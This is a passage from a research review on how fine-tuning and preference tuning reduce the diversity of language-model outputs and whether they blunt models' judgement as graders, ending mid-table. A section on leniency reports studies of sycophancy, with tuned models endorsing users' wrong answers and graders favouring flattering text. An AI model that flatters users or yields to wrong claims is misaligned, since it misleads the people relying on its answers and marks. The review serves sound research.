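Karouzos and colleagues compared whole answers on a much larger scale. The Think and Instruct lines of Olmo 3 both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order. If the method alone determined how much variety a model loses, the two lines should lose similar amounts at each stage.

Think and Instruct differ considerably in their training data. Think's SFT set has about 2.3 million examples with written reasoning, all from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's has about 2.2 million examples from a broader range of sources, including three generations of GPT models, with the reasoning removed. Their DPO sets of preference pairs draw on the same pool of prompts, but Instruct's adds longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model judged.

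Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints: the base model, three from each line, and six that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They tested them on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about contested values, with 16 answers per prompt. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

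| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss of diversity happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At that stage it lost more than Instruct on 12 of the 15 tasks, the same amount on one, and less on two. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think's two teacher models, whose answers cover a narrow range that Think learned to copy.

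Instruct's figures are harder to interpret because its SFT stage started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, rather than from the base model. The Think model had 38% of the base model's diversity at that point, and Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%. SFT therefore lowered diversity with one dataset and raised it with another, which is the study's best evidence that data matter. However, Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recovery may come from retraining a narrowed model, whatever the data.

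The shared starting point also affects which stage appears to have reduced Instruct's diversity most. Compared with the base model, Instruct lost more diversity at SFT than at DPO on average. But its SFT stage started from a different model, and compared with that one, Instruct gained diversity at SFT and then lost 23 points at DPO, or 37% of what it had before DPO. Think lost only about 11% of its remaining diversity at DPO. Preference tuning therefore narrowed the outputs of both, but it narrowed Instruct's much more, and Instruct had more diversity left to lose.

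Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little effect on Think because the chosen and rejected answers were both close to what the narrowed model would already write, which left training little to correct. They did not test this. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, which don't become more alike when the model narrows. The two lines also trained on different sets of pairs, which could account for some of the difference in DPO's effect.

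The two lines ended at similar levels, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues therefore claim only that the data determine when diversity falls and how sharply, and suggest that the final level may depend on the training objective. But Instruct descends from a Think checkpoint, so the two end points are not independent. Two lines trained separately from the base model onward would be a better test of whether a common floor exists.

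### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

The six models trained without SFT or DPO kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, so reinforcement learning does not always narrow outputs much. This is weak evidence about RLHF, because the models' rewards were for solving maths problems, passing code tests, following format instructions or a general mixture of tasks, and did not come from a reward model fitted to human preferences.

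Most of them had also changed little from the base model. Their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A GPT grader chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. A model that still writes much like its base model should be about as varied.

One code-trained version had a 67% success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, up from the base model's 2%. Its programs overall were slightly more varied than the base model's, but its correct programs were less varied, with an embedding distance of 0.07 compared with 0.12 for the base model.

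Comparing four of these models also comes close to testing the effect of the data with the method held fixed, because they share a base model and training algorithm but differ in their prompts and rewards. The version rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the code version kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that pass-or-fail tests of code narrow a model more. But much of the gap comes from a single code-reasoning task, on which the instruction-following version was twice as varied as the base model. Without that task, the figures are about 93% and 89%.

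The reinforcement learning stage for Think and Instruct used checkable rewards with no KL penalty. It slightly increased Think's diversity and slightly reduced Instruct's, but on GSM8K it reduced Instruct's by much more, an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. This was probably because the reward favoured a solution method that already worked well.

### Varied wording with similar meaning

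The Olmo 3 results fit the commenter's suspicion about poetry. Between the base model and the final Think model, the average score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.43 to 0.58, while embedding distance, which measures difference in meaning, fell from 0.32 to 0.12. By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 answers were equivalent to about 3.4 different ones, and the final models' to about 1.8. On two of the three maths sets and two of the three code sets, however, the wording also became less varied.

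Sampling temperature explains little of this. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, and the base model's embedding distance was 11% lower there than at its recommended 1.0. The comparison therefore slightly understates how much variety the tuned models lost relative to the base model's normal use.

The contradiction measure, which Kirk and colleagues had also used, gave less clear results. On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, Think's embedding distance fell by 78%, but its answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed. The reverse was true of Instruct's answers. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's answers reflected different opinions or just inconsistency.

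Think also writes out its reasoning before answering, which might itself narrow the answers, because few final answers fit a conclusion the model has already reached. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer directly by giving them an empty reasoning section. They report that this recovered no diversity.

Their own figures support this on 12 of the 15 tasks, where the average embedding distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. The three summarisation tasks are different. For summaries of Reddit posts, removing reasoning doubled the distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, but quality fell. A GPT grader preferred Think's summaries to human-written references 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without. For one set of news articles, the figure fell from 98% to 50%. Some of the recovered variety therefore probably consists of bad summaries.

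Skipping the reasoning also reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. These models had been trained to reason first, so answering directly departed from their training. The experiment shows that users can't restore variety on most tasks by turning reasoning off, but it doesn't test how varied the outputs would have been if the models had been trained on the same answers without the reasoning.

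### Chat templates

Tuned models usually receive prompts inside a chat template, fixed markup that separates the user's message from the model's answer. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (Yun and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that these templates reduce diversity.

Janus's experiments give this view some informal support. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, text-davinci-002 chose random numbers fairly evenly, and more evenly than davinci, when the prompt looked like a Python session. Its choices were much less even when the same code appeared inside a chat. The evidence from *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* is less favourable. Its Python and command-line prompts also produced varied numbers, but early attempts to rewrite them as questions and answers did not cause a collapse.

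A template could have this effect by acting as a cue. In training, the markup appears mainly alongside the tuning examples, so it may bring out the behaviour that those examples taught. The template and the training data would then be parts of one cause. Even then, if a researcher gives the template only to the tuned model, some of the apparent effect of training may come from the prompt.

### Narrowing among good answers

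Some loss of variety is desirable. A base model that gets a maths problem wrong in ten different ways will look diverse, and training that removes the mistakes will lower its diversity score. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance on tasks with checkable answers both across all 16 answers and across only the correct ones.

Suppose a base model's distance is 0.30 across all answers and 0.20 across right answers, and tuning lowers both to 0.10. The loss is 0.20 across all answers and 0.10 across right answers, so half of the total loss is real narrowing and the other half comes from removing wrong answers.

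By this method, Karouzos and colleagues report that real narrowing made up 83% of the loss on IFEval, a test of following format instructions, and 57% to 64% on maths. It made up 38% on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval. Subtracting the averages in their results table gives higher figures for some tasks, with 91% to 95% on IFEval and 62% to 65% on MBPP, depending on the line. IFEval is still the highest and HumanEval the lowest, but MBPP is now about level with maths. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the large difference between IFEval and HumanEval is clear.

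The comparison is also weak because the models' figures cover different mixes of easy and hard problems. Measuring the distance between right answers requires at least two right answers to the same problem. Only about a fifth of the base model's MBPP programs were right, so its figure comes mainly from the problems that were easiest for it. The tuned models' figures include more of the hard problems.

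Narrowing among right answers reduces the accuracy gained from voting, a common method that samples many answers and takes the most frequent one. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had less room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models with similar accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, Think without reasoning and one of the maths-trained models both scored about 49%. The maths-trained model had twice the variety among its right answers and gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think.

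Shypula and colleagues instead measured how much acceptable variety a user gets from a fixed number of samples. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input but not the program's purpose, and each model wrote 32 programs per task. They also used 100 short-story prompts.

When quality was ignored, preference-tuned models produced less varied outputs than SFT models on the embedding measure. When only valid programs were counted, they produced more varied outputs, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Models trained with reinforcement learning accounted for most of the gain, and for DPO alone the difference from SFT was too small to be statistically reliable. Stories showed the same reversal once the measure took quality into account.

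An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, and 9 of them do different things. A preference-tuned model writes 24 valid programs out of 32, and 16 of them do different things. The tuned model repeats itself more, since a third of its valid programs are duplicates, but the user still gets 16 different valid programs, compared with 9 from the SFT model.

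The results roughly fit this pattern. Counting only valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models, by more than one standard deviation. This matches the narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3. Useful variety still rose because the preference-tuned models wrote more valid programs.

That gain may be somewhat inflated. Shypula and colleagues' pairwise score for programs counts a pair as different if one program is valid and the other is broken. A model that wrote 16 identical valid programs and 16 broken ones would score 52%, although it had produced only one usable idea. Raising the share of valid programs from a low level can therefore raise the score without adding variety. The score for stories doesn't have this problem, but a tuned GPT model judges both quality and similarity. If that grader rates the style of other tuned models more highly, it will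 count more of their stories as good.

The count of good and distinct outputs is the more relevant measure for a user who wants 20 usable story ideas. But it can mislead a researcher who wants to know whether training made the model favour one kind of good answer, because a large rise in quality can increase the count even when variety falls.

### Fine-tuning towards human variety

If models copy the variety of their training examples, varied examples should be able to reverse the narrowing. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with SFT on answers from many people. They measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

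C(p) = Σ p(a)²,

where p(a) is the probability of answer a. They then divided the model's collision probability by that of the human population. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as people are. A higher ratio means too little variety, and a lower one means too much.

If people split 60/40 between two answers, their collision probability is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that gives the majority's answer 98.3% of the time has a collision probability of 0.97 and a ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a model is accurate, because a model that reversed the split and gave the minority's answer 60% of the time would also have a ratio of 1.

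Skobelev and colleagues proved that the gap between model and population is limited:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q),

where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. If the KL divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. SFT trains the model to reduce this same divergence, measured from the examples to the model. With enough representative examples and a model able to fit them, its variety must therefore approach that of the people who wrote them.

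A model trained on few examples can end up either too narrow or too varied. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, but small samples leave one model at 60/40 and another at 40/60. The average of the two models is right, yet each has a collision probability (the chance that two answers match) of 0.52, above the true 0.50. Such random error makes models look too narrow. A model can also start out too varied, for instance by still giving some probability to answers that people never choose. Skobelev and colleagues found errors in both directions when they trained thousands of small models on artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew.

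They then fine-tuned four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a survey question. They call the models before this fine-tuning "base models", but developers had already trained all four to follow instructions. Three of the four began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning about one-third to two-thirds of the human variety. After roughly 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

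Smaller datasets sometimes narrowed outputs further. The ratio for Qwen3.5-2B, the model that began closest to human variety, rose to 2.2 on one survey early in training before it recovered. A developer who stopped training at that point would have concluded that SFT causes narrowing.

In their third and last experiment, on code, Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of four models' programs with that of human solutions that had passed a set of tests. Before fine-tuning, two models were too varied and two were not varied enough, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 matches the human solutions. Fine-tuning on those solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1. Some of the excess variety may have come from mistakes, because the models' programs only had to be syntactically valid Python and didn't have to pass the tests.

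These results show that a tuned model's narrowness is not permanent and that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow outputs. They don't show that preference tuning is harmless, because Skobelev and colleagues did not test it, and the researchers acknowledge that the preference objective can still narrow outputs however much preference data a developer collects. SFT aims to match the distribution of its examples, but the KL-penalised optimum for preference tuning can be much narrower than the preferences behind it.

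### A test with the data held fixed

Karouzos and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no existing study had separated the effects of the training method from those of the data. Their study compares two lines of models trained with the same sequence of methods on different data. The two lines share an SFT checkpoint, and the study covers only one model family, at 7 billion parameters. Kirk and colleagues kept the starting model fixed, but their SFT stage used written summaries and their RLHF stage used comparisons, so the method and the data changed together.

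A cleaner test would start with one SFT model and one set of preference pairs. Researchers would train one copy of the model with further SFT on the chosen answers only, a second with DPO on the pairs, and a third with RLHF, using a reward model fitted to the same pairs. All three would need the same prompts and chat template. Because the methods may improve quality at different rates, researchers would have to compare diversity among good answers at checkpoints of equal quality.

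Researchers could test the two views with preference data they build themselves. Suppose each prompt has two good answers that the model is equally likely to give at the start, and 60% of the pairs favour answer A. SFT on the chosen answers should lead the model to give A about 60% of the time. DPO with β at 0.1 should raise that to about 98% at its theoretical optimum. If DPO stayed near 60% even after long training and at small values of β, the preference objective would be a poor explanation of narrowing. If it approached 98%, the data could not be the whole cause, because the SFT model would have learned from the same choices.

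A second comparison would keep the training method fixed and change the source of the answers, for example by using ten teacher models instead of two, with the same prompts, number of examples and average quality. If this changed diversity more than switching from SFT to DPO did, developers would gain more from broader data than from a new objective. The size of the DPO effect may also depend on the data, since DPO removed far more variety from Instruct than from Think. Researchers would therefore need to run both comparisons twice, starting once from a narrow SFT model and once from a varied one.

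## The view that tuning blunts a model's judgement

The main argument for expecting tuning to blunt a model's judgement as a grader is that a tuned model produces a score by the same process as the next word of a story. If tuning leads a model to name many of its heroines Elara, it might also lead it to give many essays an 8.

A second argument is that if annotators prefer agreeable answers, a model tuned on their choices learns to please people, including by giving generous marks. Both arguments predict that marks will bunch at the high end, but they describe different faults, so evidence for one does not support the other.

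### Two routes to bunched scores

The first way tuning could blunt a model's judgement is by concentrating its outputs, which requires the narrowing to carry over from answers to marks. Preference pairs consist mostly of answers to users' requests. Few of them compare a mark of 7 with a mark of 8, so the training objective does little directly to make the model favour either.

Even if narrowing carries over, it blunts a grader only when the probabilities concentrate on the same score for different items. Suppose a base model grades a weak essay and puts 25% of its probability on a 6, 35% on a 7 and 40% on an 8. For a good essay it puts 20% on a 7, 45% on an 8 and 35% on a 9. The average scores are 7.15 and 8.15, one point apart. Now suppose tuning raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to sum to 1, as the preference objective does to raters' shares when β is 0.1.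 The averages become 7.78 and 8.07. At the twentieth power they are 7.94 and 8.01.

The gap almost disappears because 8 was the base model's most likely score for both essays. If the most likely scores had been 7 and 9, the same process would have kept the essays about two points apart. The concentration argument therefore depends on which score was most likely for each essay before tuning.

A lenient grader that adds two points to every mark changes neither the order nor the spread until the marks reach the top of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 9, work that deserves a 4, 5 or 6 gets a 6, 7 or 8, but work that deserves a 7, 8 or 9 all gets a 9. Leniency therefore hides differences among good work first. Researchers can detect it by comparing a grader's average mark with the average human mark for the same items, whereas concentration shows up in the probabilities for a single item.

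### Evidence for leniency

The case that tuning makes graders lenient rests mostly on research into sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference tuning increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. A small β would then amplify a mild preference for agreement, as it does any other majority preference.

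Preference data do lean toward agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three language models to compare the preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets. All three models rated the preferred answers as more agreeable on average in every dataset. In HH-RLHF, a widely used collection, one of the models rated the preferred answer as more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and the rejected answer in 24.9%, with no difference in the rest. In the Community Alignment dataset, the gap was only 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

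However, models may become agreeable before preference tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks three open model families through training. In one test, base models already often gave in to a user and endorsed a wrong answer, and this became more common between the base and final versions of every family. In two of the three, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the increase came before preference tuning. Tülu 3's preference stage (DPO) added 7.2 percentage points, mainly on philosophy questions, and SmolLM3's added nothing. In a separate test, emotional validation and indirect wording jumped at supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in every family. If tuned graders are lenient, SFT could be at least as responsible as preference tuning.

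None of these studies measured the marks that models give. A model that gives in to a user's objection is responding to the person in the conversation, but a grader usually marks a third party's work, and the person who asked for the mark may want a harsh one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) comes closer to grading. It found that language models used as graders chose a sycophantic version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for human judges. But a grader that prefers flattery in the text it judges could still give low marks overall. The study also did not compare the graders with their base models.

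Leniency therefore remains a plausible mechanism, but none of these studies tests it directly. A direct test would only need to compare the average marks that a base model and its tuned version give to the same human-scored items. Researchers could strengthen the test by telling the grader in half the cases that the user wrote the work.

### Scores before and after tuning

The evidence on concentration is more direct. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the base versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B with the tuned versions their developers released. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards.

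Each model did three grading tasks, using a scale from 0 to 9. It graded 1,000 translations in each of seven language pairs. It also graded corrections of grammatical errors in one English and two Japanese datasets of about 3,400 to 3,800 sentences each. Finally, it rated how difficult a word was in its sentence, in nine languages. All the items also had human scores.

The prompt described the scale, asked for a score with no explanation and contained no worked examples. Sato and colleagues drew ten scores per item at a temperature of 0.7. They discarded outputs that were not numbers, moved any score outside the range to its nearest end, and averaged the resulting scores.

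The base models' scores were fairly spread out. On translations and grammar, the tuned models' scores clustered around 8, and their distribution was much the same across datasets, although the distribution of human scores varied. Sato and colleagues measured this clustering with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values sit in a sharp peak. They measured grading quality with Pearson's r, the correlation between a model's scores and the human ones, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

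The most striking result is that Gemma became a clearly worse grader of English-German translations after tuning. Kurtosis rose from 0.27 to 128.17, and the correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08, too low to distinguish reliably from zero.

Few of the other results look like this. The totals below cover 76 comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, across four models and 19 datasets.

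| | Comparisons | Kurtosis rose | Correlation with people rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 28 | 15 | 24 |
| Grammar correction | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Word difficulty | 36 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 76 | 57 | 65 |

Kurtosis usually rose, as Sato and colleagues claim, but in translation it rose in barely more than half the comparisons. Gemma's rose in all seven language pairs, Mistral's in five, Llama's in two and Qwen's in one. Correlation with human scores improved in most comparisons for each kind of task. All four declines in translation were for Gemma. Grammar also had four declines, three for Llama and one of 0.01 for Qwen.

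A few of the published figures are doubtful. The main results list tuned Qwen's kurtosis on English-German as 21.05, the same as Llama's, but two later tables list it as 4.21. The lower figure is probably right, and kurtosis rose in either case. The two word-difficulty correlations that did not change are both in Sinhala, where the table marks correlations of 0.00 as statistically significant, so those entries may be misprints.

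Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the tuned models generally did better, and they attribute this to the models' ability to follow instructions. But they argue that bunching takes away part of the benefit, so they tested remedies such as changing the score range.

The tables offer some support for this weaker claim, since correlation with human scores fell only in comparisons where bunching, as measured by kurtosis, increased. Even in those 57 comparisons, though, correlation usually improved. It rose in 46, fell in nine and stayed level in two. In the 19 comparisons where kurtosis fell, correlation always rose.

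Sato and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.60 between kurtosis and grading quality, in both translation and grammar. Their tables give this figure when only the tuned models are included. The correlation is thus between tuned graders, across different models and datasets, and does not show what tuning did to any of them. Gemma might grade some translations badly for reasons unrelated to its bunching.

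The correlation between the change in kurtosis and the change in r is more relevant. For translation, it is also about −0.6, so graders whose kurtosis rose more tended to gain less in r. Without Gemma on English-German, it weakens to about −0.3. For grammar, it is about +0.6, the opposite of what the blunting view predicts. This is mainly because of Mistral, whose kurtosis rose more than any other model's while its average correlation with human scores rose from 0.02 to 0.29.

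### What kurtosis misses

Sato and colleagues chose kurtosis over variance because they wanted to detect scores gathering at particular values, and not just a narrow range. The calculation takes each score's distance from the mean, divides it by the standard deviation, raises the result to the fourth power, averages over all items and subtracts 3:

kurtosis = average of ((x − m) / s)⁴ − 3,

where x is a score, m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 0.

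Dividing by s, the standard deviation, removes the spread from the calculation. In the earlier example of three graders, grader B gave scores between 6.8 and 7.7 to answers whose true qualities ran from 3 to 9, yet its scores and the true qualities have exactly the same kurtosis, −1.36. Grader A gave every answer an 8, so its standard deviation is zero and its kurtosis is undefined.

High kurtosis depends heavily on a few unusual scores. If a grader gives 992 of 1,000 translations an 8 and the other eight a 0, the kurtosis is about 120, close to Gemma's on English-German. It is the same if those eight get a 7 instead, even though the grader may have identified eight disastrous translations in the first case and has hardly distinguished between any in the second.

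A grader that uses only two scores, each half the time, has a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value, even though its scores are bunched. This may explain why kurtosis fell for Llama and Qwen on Romanian-English, to −1.45 and −0.84, although Sato and colleagues describe the tuned models' scores there as heavily concentrated on specific values. Those two graders also had the highest correlations with human scores in the study, at 0.77 and 0.78.

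Sato and colleagues calculated a simpler measure for each item, the share of its ten sampled scores that matched the most common score in the dataset. In translation, three of the four models tended to give that score more often to more fluent text. The relationship was weak, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.31 for a measure of how unpredictable the text was. It is also ambiguous, since a fluent translation may deserve the common score. They did not report the share before and after tuning, a comparison that would have tested their main claim more directly.

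The same ambiguity affects the comparison between languages. Bunching was weaker for translations from Nepali and Sinhala, which Sato and colleagues suggest may be because these languages appear less often in tuning data. But how much bunching is appropriate depends on the translations. The human scores for English-German, where bunching was strongest, also had the highest kurtosis of the seven language pairs. Gemma's collapse happened on this pair, which was hard for all the models, with a best correlation of only 0.38.

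### Varied scores as noise

Some of the variety in the base models' scores is probably noise, though it can look like finer judgement. A program that ignored the text and averaged ten random whole numbers from 0 to 9 would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.9 and a kurtosis of about −0.1, which would make it an almost perfectly unbiased grader by this study's standard.

Sato and colleagues acknowledge that base models may look unbiased because they follow instructions poorly and return random scores. Base Mistral came close to this on grammar, where its scores had a kurtosis between 0.08 and 0.34 and correlations with human scores of 0.03, −0.01 and 0.03. After tuning, its scores were much more bunched but contained some information about quality, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.32.

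This doesn't apply to every base model. Base Qwen reached 0.74 on Romanian-English, which is far from random, and tuning added only 0.04. Tuning generally helped most where the base model had done worst. It would produce this pattern if it mainly taught the models to do the task as asked, whether or not it also changed their judgement of quality.

The prompt may also have put the base models at a disadvantage, because an instruction without examples is a weak guide for a model that only continues text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of whether models favour their own answers, gave base models worked examples before asking them to judge and gave tuned models none. Adding examples for three tuned models changed the results by at most four percentage points, so tuned models seem to need such help much less. With examples in the prompt, Sato and colleagues' base models might have graded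 better and had a different kurtosis, and the tuned models' advantage might have been smaller.

The study cannot show which part of tuning caused any of these changes, so its results are evidence about tuned models in general, not preference optimisation in particular. Sato and colleagues use "alignment" to mean instruction tuning and preference tuning together, and compare each base model with its fully tuned version. They note as a limitation that the developers had not disclosed all of their methods and data. Scores could bunch together because 8 was a common mark in the SFT examples, because of the preference pairs, or because of both.

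The word-difficulty task helps to separate concentration of scores from leniency. A high score on that task means that a word is hard, so leniency gives a grader no reason to score high. Kurtosis still rose in 30 of 36 comparisons, a larger share than in translation. Kurtosis is a flawed measure, but it should not have risen so consistently on this task if leniency were the whole explanation for the concentration.

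### Judging stories at each training stage

Comparing a model at each stage of training can show when its judgement as a grader changes. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two open 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from base model through SFT and DPO. OLMo-2 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They had the models write short stories and judge stories by the other family.

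They wanted to know whether a model whose writing had become predictable would also come to reward predictable writing. They measured predictability as the average negative log-probability per token that another model assigns to a story, where a lower value means a more predictable story. The tuned OLMo-2 models' stories were 7.0% to 9.2% more predictable than the base model's, and the tuned Zephyr models' were 24% to 25% more predictable. When an outside model scored the stories, almost all of this change came at supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

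The judges saw two stories and completed a sentence that named the better one as A or B. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured the probability of each letter, which let them use base models that couldn't reliably write out a verdict. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Each judge compared 200 pairs, and they held length constant in the analysis.

Tuning hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. By the best estimate, no tuned judge became even one percentage point more likely to pick the more predictable story. The study used only ten writing prompts, so a larger shift is possible, with an upper bound of 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. The OLMo-2 base model already leaned towards predictable stories by about 2.6 points, and the data can't rule out a doubling of that lean.

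This weakens the inference that a model that writes narrowly also judges narrowly. Both families' writing had changed considerably, but their taste as judges had not measurably changed with it. The result doesn't rule out the concentration argument, because a grader's choice between two stories doesn't show whether it would give both an 8.

Nik Khah and Bahreini did find one loss of judgement. Before the main test, they checked whether each judge chose an intact story over the same words in random order in at least 80% of pairs. When the prompt asked for the "more creative" story, both base models passed and every tuned model failed. Zephyr's SFT model preferred the scrambled version 87% of the time, and some other tuned models mostly picked the same position, A or B, regardless of which story was there. When the prompt asked which was "better", every model passed.

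Zephyr's SFT model failed badly before any preference tuning, so DPO cannot be the cause in that family. The tuned models also passed when asked which text was "better", so they could still tell a story from a jumble. Perhaps some of them had come to treat "creative" as meaning unusual, which would favour scrambled text but would not explain a fixed preference for one position. Tuning also made the judges more sensitive to story length and display order. These biases in choosing between two texts are real faults, but a grader can have them without bunching its scores.

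### Reward models built from different checkpoints

If preference tuning destroyed a model's information about quality, reward models built from that model should perform worse. Developers can start a reward model from the base model or from any later checkpoint. Two groups have compared starting points in the Tülu 3 line, which is tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. Both groups call the starting checkpoint the "base model", even if it has already been tuned.

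In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts covering facts, maths, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model had to score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They trained the reward models on about 350,000 preference pairs from two collections.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller preference dataset and the original RewardBench, which has one good and one bad answer per prompt. The table gives both groups' results as percentages and also includes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own tuned version of the same base model.

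| Starting checkpoint | Malik and colleagues, overall | Ahrabian and colleagues, overall | Ahrabian and colleagues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 64.9 | 72.9 | 79.1 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 68.2 | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 68.7 | 81.6 | 80.1 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 80.2 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 |

In both studies, the base model was the worst starting point overall. Malik and colleagues found the same with Qwen 2.5 7B, where a reward model trained from the base version scored 68.2% and one trained from the tuned version scored 73.3%. Tuning as a whole did not make these models worse at learning what people prefer.

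The studies disagree about the steps after SFT. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO lowered the overall result by 2.6 points and the next stage lowered it by another 1.4. Reasoning fell most, from 85.8% after SFT to 78.5% after the two later stages, slightly below the base model's 79.1%. Hermes 3, another model tuned from Llama 3.1 8B with SFT and DPO, scored 74.0% on reasoning.

They suggest that focusing on matching human preferences slightly degrades other abilities. The last stage trains models on maths, so they were surprised that it hurt reasoning, and they note that 69% of the reasoning items are about code. They also caution that few public models allow this kind of comparison. A decline is not inevitable. Meta used preference optimisation in tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, yet the reward model built from it did almost as well on reasoning as the one built from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint.

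Malik and colleagues' results show little effect of preference tuning in either direction. The figures in the table come from reward models trained on both preference collections, where starting from the DPO checkpoint was half a point better than starting from the SFT checkpoint. With only one collection, starting from DPO was worse, by 1.5 points for one and 0.7 for the other. Each figure is the best of several runs with different training settings, and the researchers ran most of their initial trials on the SFT checkpoint, which gave it more chances to do well. Differences of about a point are therefore too small to interpret.

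The amount of training data might explain part of the disagreement. A reward model trained on a small dataset relies more on what its starting checkpoint already contains, so Ahrabian and colleagues' method may be better at exposing damage from DPO. Training on 350,000 pairs could repair much of that damage. But the benchmarks also cover different skills, and neither group varied the amount of data while keeping the rest of the method fixed.

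One category of RewardBench 2 is more relevant to narrowing because its questions have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Starting the reward model from the base model gave a score of 54.1% on this category, compared with 60.6% from the SFT model, 64.0% from the DPO model and 62.8% from the model after reinforcement learning. The score rose between the SFT and DPO models, but it should have fallen if DPO had left the model with arbitrary favourites among good answers and the reward model had inherited them.

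Scores for safety and for detecting off-topic answers fell by 3.8 and 3.4 points from SFT to DPO, while the maths score rose by 4.9. This looks more like a shift in what the models were good at than a general loss of judgement.

Reward models test the blunting view only indirectly. They replace the way the tuned model gives scores with a new output layer, and their training also changes the rest of the network. A tuned model could retain everything it needs to tell good work from bad and still give every piece a mark of 8.

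### Base and tuned models as graders

A more direct test is to have a base model and its tuned version grade the same texts, but the result is hard to interpret. When r rises after tuning, as Sato and colleagues usually found, the model may have become a better judge of quality, or it may only have become better at following the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that base models can recognise quality better than their performance as graders indicates. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave base models two worked examples and asked them to choose between a good answer and a deliberately degraded version of similar length. The base models that did better on this task tended to write better after tuning, with correlations above 0.9. Language models wrote and checked the answers, so the flaws may be easier to spot than those in ordinary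 work. The correlation is also between a base model's judging and its tuned version's writing, so it doesn't show whether tuning makes a model's judging better or worse.

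## The view that the distinctions survive and the scoring method hides them

Some researchers accept that tuned graders give many items the same score, but argue that the models can still tell those items apart. They think a program discards much of the grader's judgement when it reduces the output to one whole number. For example, a grader may give two essays an 8 because 8 is the most likely score for each, even though the next most likely score is 7 for one and 9 for the other. If this is the main reason so many scores are the same, users can fix much of the problem by changing how they extract scores from the model, without retraining it.

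### What the most likely score leaves out

Suppose a tuned grader marks two answers and gives these probabilities to the scores 7, 8 and 9.

| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker answer | 30% | 60% | 10% | 8 | 7.8 |
| Stronger answer | 10% | 60% | 30% | 8 | 8.2 |

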